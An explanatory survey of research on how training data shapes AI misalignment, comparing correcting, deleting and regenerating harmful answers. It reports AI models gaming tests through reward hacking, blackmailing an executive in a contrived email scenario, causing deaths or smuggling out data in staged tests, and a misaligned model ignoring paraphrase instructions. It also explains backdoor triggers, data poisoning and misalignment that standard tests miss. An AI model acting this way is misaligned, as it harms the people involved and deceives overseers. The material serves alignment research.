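Gemini-3.5-flash-lite, a small Google model, rewrote the answers and was given both the question and the bad answer. For corrections, it was instructed to give accurate, safe and substantive advice in the same format and tone, within 25% of the original length. A judge model gave the original answers an average score of 81.0 out of 100 for bad advice, and the corrections 1.7. Of the 1,712 corrections at the 25% level, a second judge still scored 14 above 50.

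The 685 faithful paraphrases scored 82.9 for bad advice, compared with 81.6 for the originals. In one paraphrase, "often considered harmless" became "completely safe", which is worse advice.

Each student then answered 56 open questions 20 times each, using questions that Betley and colleagues published. A judge model, GPT-5.6-luna, rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that were misaligned. Students trained on the untouched mixture had an average rate of 28.5%.

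| Share of bad answers treated | Deleted | Paraphrased | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | not tested | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | not tested | 14.1% |

Correcting half of the bad answers cut the misalignment rate in half. Deleting the same answers lowered it by 2.2 percentage points.

### What three training runs can establish

Every rate in the table is an average over three students, which differ in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. The three students trained on the untouched mixture had rates of 28.2%, 29.6% and 27.6%. To compare two treatments, Epifano paired students with the same random seed and tested the three differences in rate. With only three differences, a 95% confidence interval extends about two and a half standard deviations either side of their average, so a gap of a few points counts as evidence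 only if it is very similar in all three pairs.

Three runs were enough to show the main result, that correcting a quarter of the bad answers lowered the rate. The rate was 9.0 points lower than when those answers were left alone (interval 6.8 to 11.2). It was also 7.3 points lower than when they were deleted, but the size of that advantage is uncertain (interval 1.5 to 13.2). When half of the bad answers were corrected, the advantage over deleting them was 12.3 points (interval 10.0 to 14.5).

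The runs don't establish whether deleting a quarter of the bad answers helps. The average fall was 1.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 5.4 to a rise of 2.0. They also don't establish that correction beats deletion at the 10% level, where the gap was 3.6 points.

Students trained on the paraphrased answers had a rate 1.2 points higher than those trained on the originals, with an interval of −1.0 to +3.3 points. This doesn't show that paraphrasing does harm, and any benefit was probably small. Correcting the same 685 answers lowered the rate by 3.7 points, so the corrected content probably matters, though Epifano calls the paraphrase comparison inconclusive.

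This was also a weak test of whether new wording can help, because nine tenths of the bad answers stayed the same. Even deleting the other tenth changed the rate by only 0.1 points. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, the rewriting model reworded every answer. Paraphrasing all 6,849 bad medical answers would be a fairer test, but there is little reason to expect it to help much, because the claims themselves are dangerous, as they were in the radiator advice.

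Correction also lowered the rate more than deletion with a different student model and with different training data. With Gemma-4-12B as the student, correcting a quarter of the bad medical answers gave a rate 5.1 points lower than deleting them (interval 3.6 to 6.7). When Qwen trained on risky financial advice instead, the gap was 14.9 points, but its size is very uncertain because the interval runs from 3.4 to 26.4. Deletion changed the rate by 0.7 points for Gemma and 4.0 points for Qwen on financial advice, and neither change was clearly different from zero.

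Epifano also tried examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the stated test of success instead of doing the task. On a scale from 0 to 100, students trained on the untouched examples scored 63.5 for hacking, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting a quarter of the hacking examples made almost no difference. Replacing them with honest attempts at the same tasks lowered the score by 21.0 points. Epifano had set the threshold for success at 21.3 points in advance, so by the study's own rule the result is unresolved. These students never became broadly misaligned, so the experiment covers only reward hacking itself.

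### Why correction does more than deletion

Part of the explanation is that every student trained for the same number of steps, so a student with fewer examples went through them more than once. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers therefore reduced the student's training on bad advice by about 14%, not 25%. But this can't be the main reason. Deleting half of the bad answers reduced that training by about a third, more than correcting a quarter of them did, but it lowered the misalignment rate by 2.2 points, compared with 9.0 for correcting a quarter.

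The corrections must have done more than remove bad answers. When a bad answer is removed, the remaining ones still train the student to give bad advice, and the ordinary chats do little to counter this on medical questions. Training on a correct answer to the same question makes good medical advice more likely in the same situation where the other examples make it less likely. Similarly, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that two traits of Google's Gemini disappeared when a different model answered a few of the training prompts, but not when they dropped those prompts.

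The students' medical answers fit this explanation. A judge scored their answers to 200 questions that Epifano had kept out of training. Students trained with a quarter of the training answers corrected scored 12.9 points higher than students trained with those same answers deleted. When half were corrected or deleted, the gap was 26.1 points. Multiple-choice medical exams did not detect the damage from the bad advice or the improvement from correcting it. On every pooled exam score, each student was within one point of the original model, while the judged quality of their written answers differed by more than fifty points.

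The corrections might still carry something over from the bad answers, since the rewriting model saw those answers and copied their format and tone. GPT-4o's own correct answers are a partial check. Replacing a tenth of the bad answers with them gave a rate of 25.1%, compared with 24.8% for the rewriting model's corrections. With three runs, either set could be better by about three points. GPT-4o also wrote its good and bad answers together, so its correct answers may not be fully independent of the bad ones.

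### Correct answers to other questions

Some of the benefit came from having more correct medical answers in the mixture. Epifano replaced a quarter of the bad answers with an equal number of correct answers to newly written medical questions. The rate was 23.1%, roughly halfway between deletion and correction. The order was the same in a second set of three runs. Over all six runs, the new answers did 3.8 points better than deletion and 5.1 points worse than correction, but each gap was statistically clear in only one of the two sets. Correct answers to the original questions probably help more than correct answers to new ones, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that correction beats deletion.

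Epifano replaced the deleted medical answers with correct answers to questions about home repairs, bicycles and pets from Stack Exchange, a group of public question-and-answer sites. With the answers that people had written there, the rate was 26.3%, about the same as with deletion alone. With the rewriting model's answers to the same questions, it was 21.8%. The gap was statistically clear with two of the three judge models. If the gap is real, the rewriting model's way of answering made a difference even on subjects where the original answers did no harm.

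Another version told the rewriting model to answer as a careful, honest assistant that avoids harm. The rate was another 0.85 points lower, but the interval ran from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 0.2, so the instruction made no measurable difference. The data are consistent with a benefit of about two points at most. Perhaps the rewriting model already answered that way without being asked.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on human-written answers. Broad misalignment appeared only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Lightly rewriting the answers lowered the measured misalignment. The rewriting may have helped by making the text more coherent rather than by correcting harmful claims, so this result only weakly supports corrective rewriting.

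The choice of questions mattered less once a student had become misaligned. Epifano took the students with a rate of 28.5% and trained them for another 107 steps on 1,712 new examples. Corrections of the original bad answers lowered the rate to 2.4%, correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%, and ordinary chat lowered it to 14.9%.

### The length of the answers

Correct advice often needs warnings and conditions that bad advice leaves out, so a corrected dataset can easily have longer answers than the original. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show in *An Emergent Mirage* how misleading this difference in length can be. They trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe answers to the same questions, then the risky advice again. The model appeared to recover after as few as 40 safe examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

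The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the second round of risky advice did make the student misaligned again. They conclude that the apparent rapid recovery largely disappears when length is controlled for. An effect of length can therefore look like an effect of content when corrected data is compared with uncorrected data.

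Epifano's results are less vulnerable to this problem. The rewriting model had to keep each correction close to the original length, and in the later repair experiment the three sets of answers totaled about 116,000, 113,000 and 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), respectively. Such small differences in length are unlikely to explain a gap between 2.4% and 14.9%.

### Rewriting against planted backdoors

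Bad medical advice is harmful wherever it appears in the data. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a certain trigger. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested rewriting against five such attacks on four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights. Each training set had 400 poisoned examples and 400 harmless ones. In one attack, the trigger was the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request.

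Without any defence, the trained models failed to refuse, on average, 74.6% of requests that contained a trigger. This fell to 40.2% when a rewriting model first reworded the training examples under an instruction to remove malicious intent, and to 30.7% when the rewriting model also saw, for each text, the three most similar examples from a harmless collection.

Paraphrasing with no mention of safety lowered the figure to 41.0%, almost as low as the safety instruction did. This is probably because a backdoor depends on a particular string of words. A rewording of "Current year: 2024" may no longer contain the trigger, even if the rewriting model doesn't recognise anything harmful.

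Paraphrasing was much less effective when there was no trigger to break. Halloran and Bhatt trained students on 5,000 examples, 2% of them openly harmful, and tested whether the students would comply with harmful requests in general. Averaged over the four models, compliance was 69% with no rewriting, 62% after paraphrasing, 60% after rewriting with the safety instruction alone and 31% when the rewriting model also saw harmless examples. For the two Llama models, paraphrasing had no benefit. This agrees with Epifano's result for paraphrased medical advice, which used different data and a different measure.

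Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that harmless examples must help. Suppose the rewriting model behaves as though it were weighing whether a benign or a malicious text is called for. By Bayes' rule, seeing the examples multiplies the odds of "benign" by

P(examples | benign) / P(examples | malicious).

The odds rise if this ratio is above one. The proof assumes this because the examples come from a harmless collection. Only experiments can show whether the examples raise the odds for an actual rewriting model, so the case for the method depends on the measured rates.

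The rewriting model in these tests was NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, an open model whose developer had removed its tendency to refuse requests. It would probably do badly on many safety tests, but a model that refuses to work with harmful text can't rewrite it. A good rewriting model has to follow the instruction to remove harm, which is a different ability from refusing harmful requests.

### When only some of the answers are corrected

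In the main comparisons, at least half of the bad medical answers remained in Epifano's mixtures. Some bad examples would also remain in practice, because no method finds them all. Epifano first tried to locate the harmful examples by estimating how much each one had contributed to the student's misaligned answers. For the best version, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.87 on the ten groups of examples used to develop it, but −0.05 on twenty new groups.

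Using a judge model to rate the answers for harm worked better and cost a few dollars. Correcting the quarter rated most harmful lowered the misalignment rate by 3.5 points more than correcting a random quarter. The extra benefit was 2.2 points for Gemma, and there was none for financial advice. The drawback is that the remaining bad answers are not a random sample. The judge rated them less harmful, and they may have other things in common.

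In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show why that could matter. They built a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when the prompt described the user as bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

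They found a larger effect when they mixed insecure code into ordinary chat. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% when GPT-4o was told to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles a coding task. The harmless examples had confined the misbehaviour to contexts similar to the harmful examples, so a standard test would miss it.

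Harmless data can even strengthen an effect that was too weak to notice. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

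The explanation they suggest is that the first student has no way to tell what the faint German influence belongs to. Number lists and the name Michael always occur together, and training attributes the influence mostly to the lists, since they are the more prominent feature. The added lists show that number lists without Michael come with no German influence, so the name must be responsible. In a simplified statistical model of this, the share of the trait that appears in response to the name is

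L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task or to the name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to about 0.76, while adding unrelated examples (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

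The formula does not cover every result. Another student, built on Gemma-3-4B, was trained on 50,000 poisoned number lists and no clean ones, and it still learned to answer Michael in German. The formula does fit the finding that the clean data must resemble the poisoned data. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers made the German disappear completely.

They found a similar effect with reward hacking. The harmful examples came with an instruction that only passing the grading script mattered, and the clean ones came with an ordinary instruction. Students trained on the harmful examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the grading-script instruction. When only a fifth of the examples were harmful and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary instruction, the rate was 4.5%, about the same as before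 training.

Applying these findings to partly rewritten datasets is an inference, because neither team corrected some answers in a harmful dataset and left the rest. But corrections have the main property the formula requires, because a good corrective rewrite keeps the subject, format and length of the original. In the garage example, suppose the rewriting model corrects dangerous advice about petrol engines but misses dangerous advice about electric car batteries. The student then trains on similar-looking answers that are safe for petrol cars and dangerous for electric ones, much like the recipes with and without fish.

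Epifano chose at random which answers to correct, so the questions with bad answers didn't differ systematically from those with corrected answers. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to what happens when the remaining bad answers share a topic or style. The bad answers do differ in topic from the ordinary chats, since they are all medical and the chats mostly are not. But Epifano didn't test whether the students behaved worse in medical contexts than on the 56 standard questions, and acknowledges that the deleted, corrected and repaired students could all have misalignment that those questions don't reveal.

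For openly harmful advice, hidden misalignment seems a more likely problem than strengthened misalignment. Clarke and colleagues looked for the strengthening effect in a dataset of risky financial advice and didn't find it, because students trained on the bad advice alone were already misaligned. When the researchers put a meaningless tag in the instructions for the bad advice and added 30,000 ordinary examples without the tag, the students gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time with the tag and at most 3.6% of the time without it. The strengthening effect is a greater concern for faint traces, such as those in number lists, which a developer might test alone and judge harmless.

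Correction has one advantage over deletion. If the bad answers share some feature of the question, such as a mention of electric cars, correcting even some of them gives the student examples in which that feature comes with a good answer. If only some are deleted instead, every remaining example with that feature still has a bad answer. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising anything that marks where an example came from, such as a template or a tag, before mixing data from several sources, but they have not tested this. Passing every answer, including the good ones, through the same rewriting model would make the answers more uniform but leave any telltale features of the questions unchanged.

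## Gemini's traits when another model answers the same prompts

A developer can find bad medical advice by reading it, but many of a model's unwanted traits are hard to trace to particular training examples. In June 2026, Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind studied three such traits in Gemini and tried to identify which training answers caused them. They used regeneration, which meant replacing Gemini's answers to some or all of the prompts with new answers from other models.

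The researchers already had a reason to suspect the training answers. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) describes an experiment that took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Gemini's usual examples. Without any of the later training stages, these models scored much like the finished products on a range of safety tests. The researchers don't extend this claim to other companies' models. One reader suggested that Google's later safety training may be ineffective, and another asked how much of the result came from pretraining alone. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list both investigations under a programme that aims to change the Gemini models people use.

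### Three traits and four sets of answers

To measure negative emotion, the researchers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and a judge model rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. To measure date confusion, which means doubting that the year is really 2026, they sent 800 requests to summarise documents from that year and counted how often the model expressed this doubt in its reasoning or answer. They tested the third trait, blackmail, with a modified version of a well-known scenario in which a model handling a company's email learns of an executive's affair and could use it as leverage. Engels and Nanda themselves call this scenario highly contrived.

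The researchers needed a second set of training data that did not produce these traits, and chose the data for the open model Olmo 3. They drew 10,000 random prompts from it and used them to make four datasets. One kept the original answers, which came from the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Each of the other three had new answers from a single model, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or one of two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The researchers then trained the pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on each dataset. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the source model here, and Gemini 3 Flash is the student.

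The student showed date confusion and blackmail after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not after training on the original Olmo answers. When it trained on Kimi's or GLM's answers, its scores also moved towards that model's scores. The student and the prompts were the same each time, so the answers must have caused the differences.

Negative emotion, by contrast, hardly depended on which model had answered the Olmo prompts, though it was lower than in a Gemini 3 Flash trained on Gemini's usual prompts and answers. Olmo's pretrained model showed significantly less of it than Gemini's after training on the same Olmo data, so some of the tendency probably comes from Gemini's pretraining.

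Olmo almost never noticed chances to blackmail someone, so its clean record is weak evidence of how it would act if it noticed one. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the chance only slightly less often than the other students, but when it did, it was the least likely of them to use it. Training on Olmo's answers therefore affected both how often the student noticed the chance and how often it then used it.

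### Dropping the prompts or switching the teacher

Engels and Nanda then looked for the answers responsible. For date confusion, a judge model picked out the 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts and their answers leaves 9,266 prompts answered by Gemini. Switching the teacher keeps those 9,266 examples and replaces Gemini's answers to the other 734 prompts with Olmo's.

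For blackmail, they selected the 540 prompts for which either answer involved roleplay. The results had the same pattern for both traits.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Did the student show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Yes |
| Dropped | Olmo's answers | No |

When the researchers used Gemini's answers for a random share of the prompts, date confusion rose roughly in proportion to that share. Switching a random 7% of the answers should therefore have removed about 7% of the effect, but switching the answers to the 734 prompts, the 7% that mentioned dates, removed the effect.

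Gemini's other 9,266 answers were still enough to cause date confusion when the training data had no examples of how to handle dates. Engels and Nanda describe this as adjacent behaviour leaking in to fill the gap. Another model's answers fill the gap with better behaviour, much as the corrected medical answers did.

The researchers think that Gemini blackmails in the test because it readily plays a role, and that a student that learns this readiness will blackmail too. But almost every set of prompts they tried affected the blackmail rate. One set had only 89 prompts, all from the safety collection WildGuardMix, that Gemini or Olmo had refused to answer. Using Gemini's answers to those 89, under 1% of the data, increased blackmail in a student otherwise trained on Olmo's answers. By contrast, no set other than the date prompts changed date confusion more than its size would predict. Roleplay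 is therefore a plausible cause of the blackmail, but the link between date prompts and date confusion is much more specific.

The researchers found most of these sets by guessing what might matter. Someone who searched the training data for blackmail probably wouldn't think to regenerate the roleplay answers. The researchers also tried the method only on Olmo's prompts, and the results could differ on Gemini's own training prompts.

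### A replication with open models

An informal replication with openly available models supports the main result and gives exact rates. It used 20,000 prompts from the Olmo collection. The source model was Google's Gemma-4-31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run of the test. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to chat.

| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
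|---|---|
| No further training | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to all prompts | 25.8% |
| The same, with 844 roleplay prompts dropped | 26.2% |
| The same, with Qwen3.5-9B's answers to those 844 prompts | 8.7% |

Qwen3.5-9B itself blackmailed in 2% of runs, so switching 4% of the answers removed most, but not all, of the inherited blackmail. The 25.8% is an average over three training runs, which ranged from 21% to 31%. Blackmail didn't transfer when the student was the pretrained-only version of Qwen3.5-9B, whose rate never rose above 1%.

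The replication also covered political censorship. Qwen3.5-9B denied about 44% of documented facts that the Chinese government disputes or suppresses, on topics such as Tiananmen, while Llama-3.2-3B denied about 1%. After training on Qwen's answers to the Olmo prompts, Llama denied about 35%, even though a filter had removed the four answers, out of 20,000, that it flagged as sensitive for China. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from Gemma-3-27B to the training data lowered Llama's rate to about 5%. With Qwen's answers to the same questions, the rate rose to 48%.

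The choice of source model mattered for negative emotion, unlike for Gemini's traits. A Qwen student trained on answers from Gemma-3-27B, a model that easily becomes despondent, showed more negative emotion than one trained on Llama's answers. The Gemini student may already have had the tendency from pretraining, in which case neutral answers to Olmo's prompts would have done little to change it. The effect in Qwen was also small, well under one point on the ten-point scale.

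### Why filtering fails

Engels and Nanda considered seven explanations for why removing examples of a trait so often fails to remove the trait. Three of these are that pretraining determines the trait regardless of the fine-tuning data, that the prompts leave the behaviour unspecified so the student falls back on habits from pretraining, and that certain prompts encourage the trait whichever model answers them. If any of the three were the main cause, changing only the answers would make no difference. Changing them did affect date confusion and blackmail, which rules out all three as the main cause of those traits, though they remain possible for negative emotion.

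Subliminal learning is also an unlikely explanation. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that hidden traits transfer substantially less between different models than within one model. The students also had less date confusion than the models that wrote their answers but blackmailed more, which doesn't suggest simple copying. This evidence is weaker against the kind of trace in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, which passed between model families quite easily.

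Another possibility is that the student has read about Gemini during pretraining, learns from fine-tuning that it is Gemini, and behaves accordingly. If one general sense of being Gemini controlled all three traits, they should have changed in similar ways when another model wrote the answers, and they didn't. The open replication tested the same idea by removing every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but showed just as much negative emotion.

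That leaves two explanations. The student may learn from examples of the trait that are too mild for a filter to catch. Or it may infer from the answers as a whole what kind of assistant would write them, and that kind of assistant also doubts the date. Engels and Nanda take the steady rise of date confusion in the random mixtures as mild evidence for the second. In the replication, a stricter filter discarded 1,988 answers for negative emotion instead of 1,011, but the student's score only fell from 0.68 to 0.63. This fits poorly with the first explanation, unless most of the influence comes from examples too mild for any judge to flag. Under either explanation, a developer has good reason to replace bad answers with better ones instead of deleting them.

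### What fresh answers can rule out

If a student acquires a trait from paraphrased answers, the developer can't tell whether it came from the content or from wording the paraphrase kept. Having another model answer the same prompts from scratch removes both the original content and wording. If the student still acquires the trait, it must come from the choice of prompts, the student's earlier training or the model that wrote the new answers.

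Gemini did not influence the prompts in the full comparison, because they were a random sample of Olmo's prompts. It had a slight influence in the later tests, because the judge used both Gemini's and Olmo's answers to decide which prompts involved a date or roleplay. This affected which answers the researchers switched but not what the new answers contained.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tried both paraphrasing and regeneration on the same kind of data. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of its goals and another to avoid it. Both versions answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers and used them to train three smaller models, two of them from other model families. In the test, each smaller model managed an operation and had to choose between its objective and avoiding a risk to people.

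A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 58.7% of cases after training on the harm-avoiding model's answers and in 31.0% after training on the harm-accepting model's, a gap of 27.7 percentage points. The gap was 26.5 points when IBM's Granite-4.1-8B paraphrased both sets of answers, and 17.3 points when Mistral's Ministral-8B paraphrased them.

Tang and Yen tested regeneration by replacing some of the harm-accepting model's answers with the original Qwen3-32B's answers to the same questions. With half of them replaced, the student avoided harm in 47.4% of cases, up from 31.0%. With all of them replaced, the rate was 45.6%, which is not significantly different. A Granite student needed three quarters of the answers replaced to match the one trained only on the original model's answers. The paraphrasing experiment measured the gap between two students, while this one measured the level of a single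 student, so their figures can't be compared directly. Still, mixing in fresh answers brought the student to the level of those trained only on the original model's answers, while both paraphrasing models left most of the gap.

### What the student can lose

Training on another model's answers can make a student less capable, even if the other model is more capable than the student. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 Claude Opus answers that applied a philosophy of impermanence meant to make the student less self-interested. They measured ability with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and misbehaviour as the average rate at which the student caused a death or smuggled out data in staged scenarios.

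| Training data for Qwen3-32B | GPQA accuracy | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's answers | 48% | 2–3% |
| Claude's answers mixed with Qwen's own | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's answers, then Qwen's own | 71% | 41% |

Qwen's own answers were replies to 2,956 general prompts, collected before it was trained on Claude's. Mixing them into the training data from the start restored nearly all of the lost accuracy and kept most of the improvement in behaviour. Adding them afterwards also restored the accuracy but brought the misbehaviour back. This result comes from a separate series of training runs, so its direction is more reliable than its exact size.

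The benefit came from Qwen's own writing, not just from extra general examples. When Claude Sonnet answered the same 2,956 prompts, accuracy was only 39%. Part of the drop came from responses that never reached a final answer. One student trained only on Claude's answers gave a final answer to about 71% of the questions, down from 98% before training. But it also did worse on the questions it finished.

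De la Fuente and Conmy point to earlier research suggesting that the other model's answers push the student into an unfamiliar style of reasoning. This would explain why fairly little of the student's own writing restores so much of its ability. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) similarly reports severe drops in reasoning models' coding ability after fine-tuning. Its researchers concluded that the main cause was training on text the student hadn't written, though they first suspected poor answers or overly simple prompts. Their remedy is to have the two models take turns writing parts of each answer.

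The loss doesn't always occur. Tang and Yen's student models generally did better on new science questions after training on a larger model's answers to similar ones, and replacing the harm-accepting model's answers had no significant effect on accuracy. Engels and Nanda tested for the three traits but not for general ability, so their experiments don't show how switching a few hundred answers would affect Gemini's general ability.

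The choice of rewriting model also affects how much ability the student loses. In smaller experiments, de la Fuente and Conmy had several models rewrite the same advice for Qwen3.5-4B to train on. Its GPQA accuracy fell from 73–74% to 57–60% with rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, but only to 67–69% with rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's family. Rewrites by the student itself preserved accuracy about as well as those by Qwen3.6-27B. A developer who wants to preserve ability therefore has a reason to choose a rewriting model closely related to the student. The owl experiment is a reason for caution, because closely related models are also the most likely to pass hidden traits to each other.

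## Preferences that the rewriting model adds

A rewriting model can also have hidden traits. Suppose the garage company's cheap model writes good, harmless drafts, but the trusted model that rewords them has a preference nobody has tested for. The rewriting step then introduces a problem that the drafts didn't have.

This matters because the rewriting model chooses the wording of everything the student trains on. Even if only part of a training set comes from a doubtful source, a developer who rewrites the whole set as a precaution passes all of it through one model. Comparing each rewrite with its original may not reveal an added preference, because a preference can pass to a student through paraphrases that keep every claim.

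### Paraphrases from a model told to love dolphins

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested this with sentences unrelated to animals. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 of them, including one about how microscopes magnify small objects. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and thought about it all the time. They then told it to paraphrase the sentences and act as "a lens, not a filter".

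GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words associated with the animal. For eagles, the excluded words included "wings", "sharp", "vision" and "heights". As a check, GPT-5-mini rescored samples of the dolphin and eagle paraphrases and rejected about 2% of those GPT-4o-mini had accepted. The researchers read the rejected ones but did not have people rate the paraphrases in general.

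The student was a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. A control student trained on paraphrases of the same sentences that GPT-4.1 nano wrote without any instruction about animals. The researchers then asked each student each of 50 versions of the favourite-animal question 200 times. The table gives the target-mention rates, where the target is the animal the rewriting model was told to love.

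| Animal | Before training | Control student | Student trained on the animal-loving model's paraphrases | Gain over control, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |

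The preferences for dolphins and eagles clearly passed to the students. The effects for elephants and wolves were small, and the owl result is compatible with no effect. Earlier attempts with dogs and flies, which used a different paraphrasing instruction, failed.

The preference for owls transferred much more strongly in the original number experiment, where the same model's rate of choosing owls rose to over 60%. One possible reason is that a model has much less choice in what to write when it paraphrases a sentence about microscopes than when it continues a number sequence. Gisler and colleagues suggest that the effect may also have been weaker because their 10,000 paraphrases covered only 1,000 different sentences.

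The control students are needed because training on paraphrases changed some preferences even when the rewriting model had none. Control paraphrases raised the student's rate for eagles by 5.3 points and its rate for elephants by 2.8 points. The elephant gain was slightly larger than the additional gain from using the elephant-loving model's paraphrases. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning on data from a model with no preference can shift these rates, and that a student's preference can rise and then fall during training. The intervals in the table reflect differences between questions, not between training runs, so the small gains for elephants and wolves are weak evidence.

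The control doesn't rule out an effect of warmer writing in general. The researchers told the animal-loving models to put their love of the animal into their answers, which may have made their writing warmer overall. "Enjoy" and "harmony" were more common in both the dolphin and the eagle paraphrases than in the control paraphrases. The counts were ten or fewer in thousands of paraphrases, and comparing so many words would produce some differences like this by chance. Still, dolphins and eagles were already the model's favourite animals, and warmer text might make a student name its favourites more often. Paraphrases from a model told to love a different animal would have been a better control.

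### Sentences that insulted the animal

Gisler and colleagues then had the rewriting model paraphrase attacks on the animal it was supposed to love. Claude wrote 1,000 sentences hostile to dolphins and 1,000 hostile to eagles. One sentence described the dolphin's appearance as bloated and displeasing.

The preference passed to the students almost exactly as before. The student trained on the dolphin-loving model's insults named dolphins in 52.5% of answers, 18.1 points more than its control (34.4%). For eagles, the difference was 12.8 points. Since the researchers used new sentences and trained new students, this is also a partial replication of the first experiment.

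The rewriting model sometimes toned down the insults. In one paraphrase, "brutal predators" became "fierce hunters", and in another, dolphins that had competed "violently" for mates were "passionately vying" for them. A proposal to take money away from dolphins became a proposal to give them more. But the second judge found only seven paraphrases that softened or reversed the meaning among the roughly 2,200 dolphin paraphrases that the first judge accepted. At that rate, a training set of 10,000 would contain about 30. Sentences about microscopes and other neutral subjects, which had no insults to soften, gave about the same gain.

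The insults had no measurable effect of their own, which makes the result less surprising. The control student trained on insults to dolphins was no less likely to name dolphins than before training. Each training prompt contained the original insult, so the student was learning to reword insults, which doesn't require agreeing with them. The insulting content therefore didn't counteract the preference in the wording. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that text expressing the model's own opinions might do more to block a preference. In the garage example, the student would train on customers' questions and the replies, and the corrected medical answers showed that the content of replies does affect such a student.

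### A misaligned model told to paraphrase faithfully

An informal experiment from December 2025 used a more worrying trait, misalignment. The researchers took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that others had trained to be misaligned and told it to paraphrase the answers in the Alpaca collection while preserving all facts, constraints and intent.

The model often ignored this. Given three ordinary tips for staying healthy, it recommended high-calorie foods and less sleep. The researchers therefore had a judge model score every paraphrase for alignment from 0 to 100 and removed those that scored below 78, which raised the average score from about 50 to about 80. They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

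The student's misalignment rate on nine standard questions was 5.5%, compared with 0.32% for the same model before training. In one answer to a question about making money quickly, the student recommended aggressive day trading and "stealing money from your family members" to invest more.

This experiment is harder to interpret than the one with dolphins. The filter screened for harmful advice, not changes of meaning, and a paraphrase that scores 80 may still give slightly worse advice than the original. The student could have learned from that content directly, as in other cases of emergent misalignment. The 0.32% is the rate for a model with no further training, so some of the increase may come from training on paraphrases of any kind. A student trained on an aligned Llama's paraphrases would have been a fairer comparison. Even so, a developer who told this model to paraphrase faithfully,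 and then removed everything a judge considered harmful, would have ended up with a more misaligned student.

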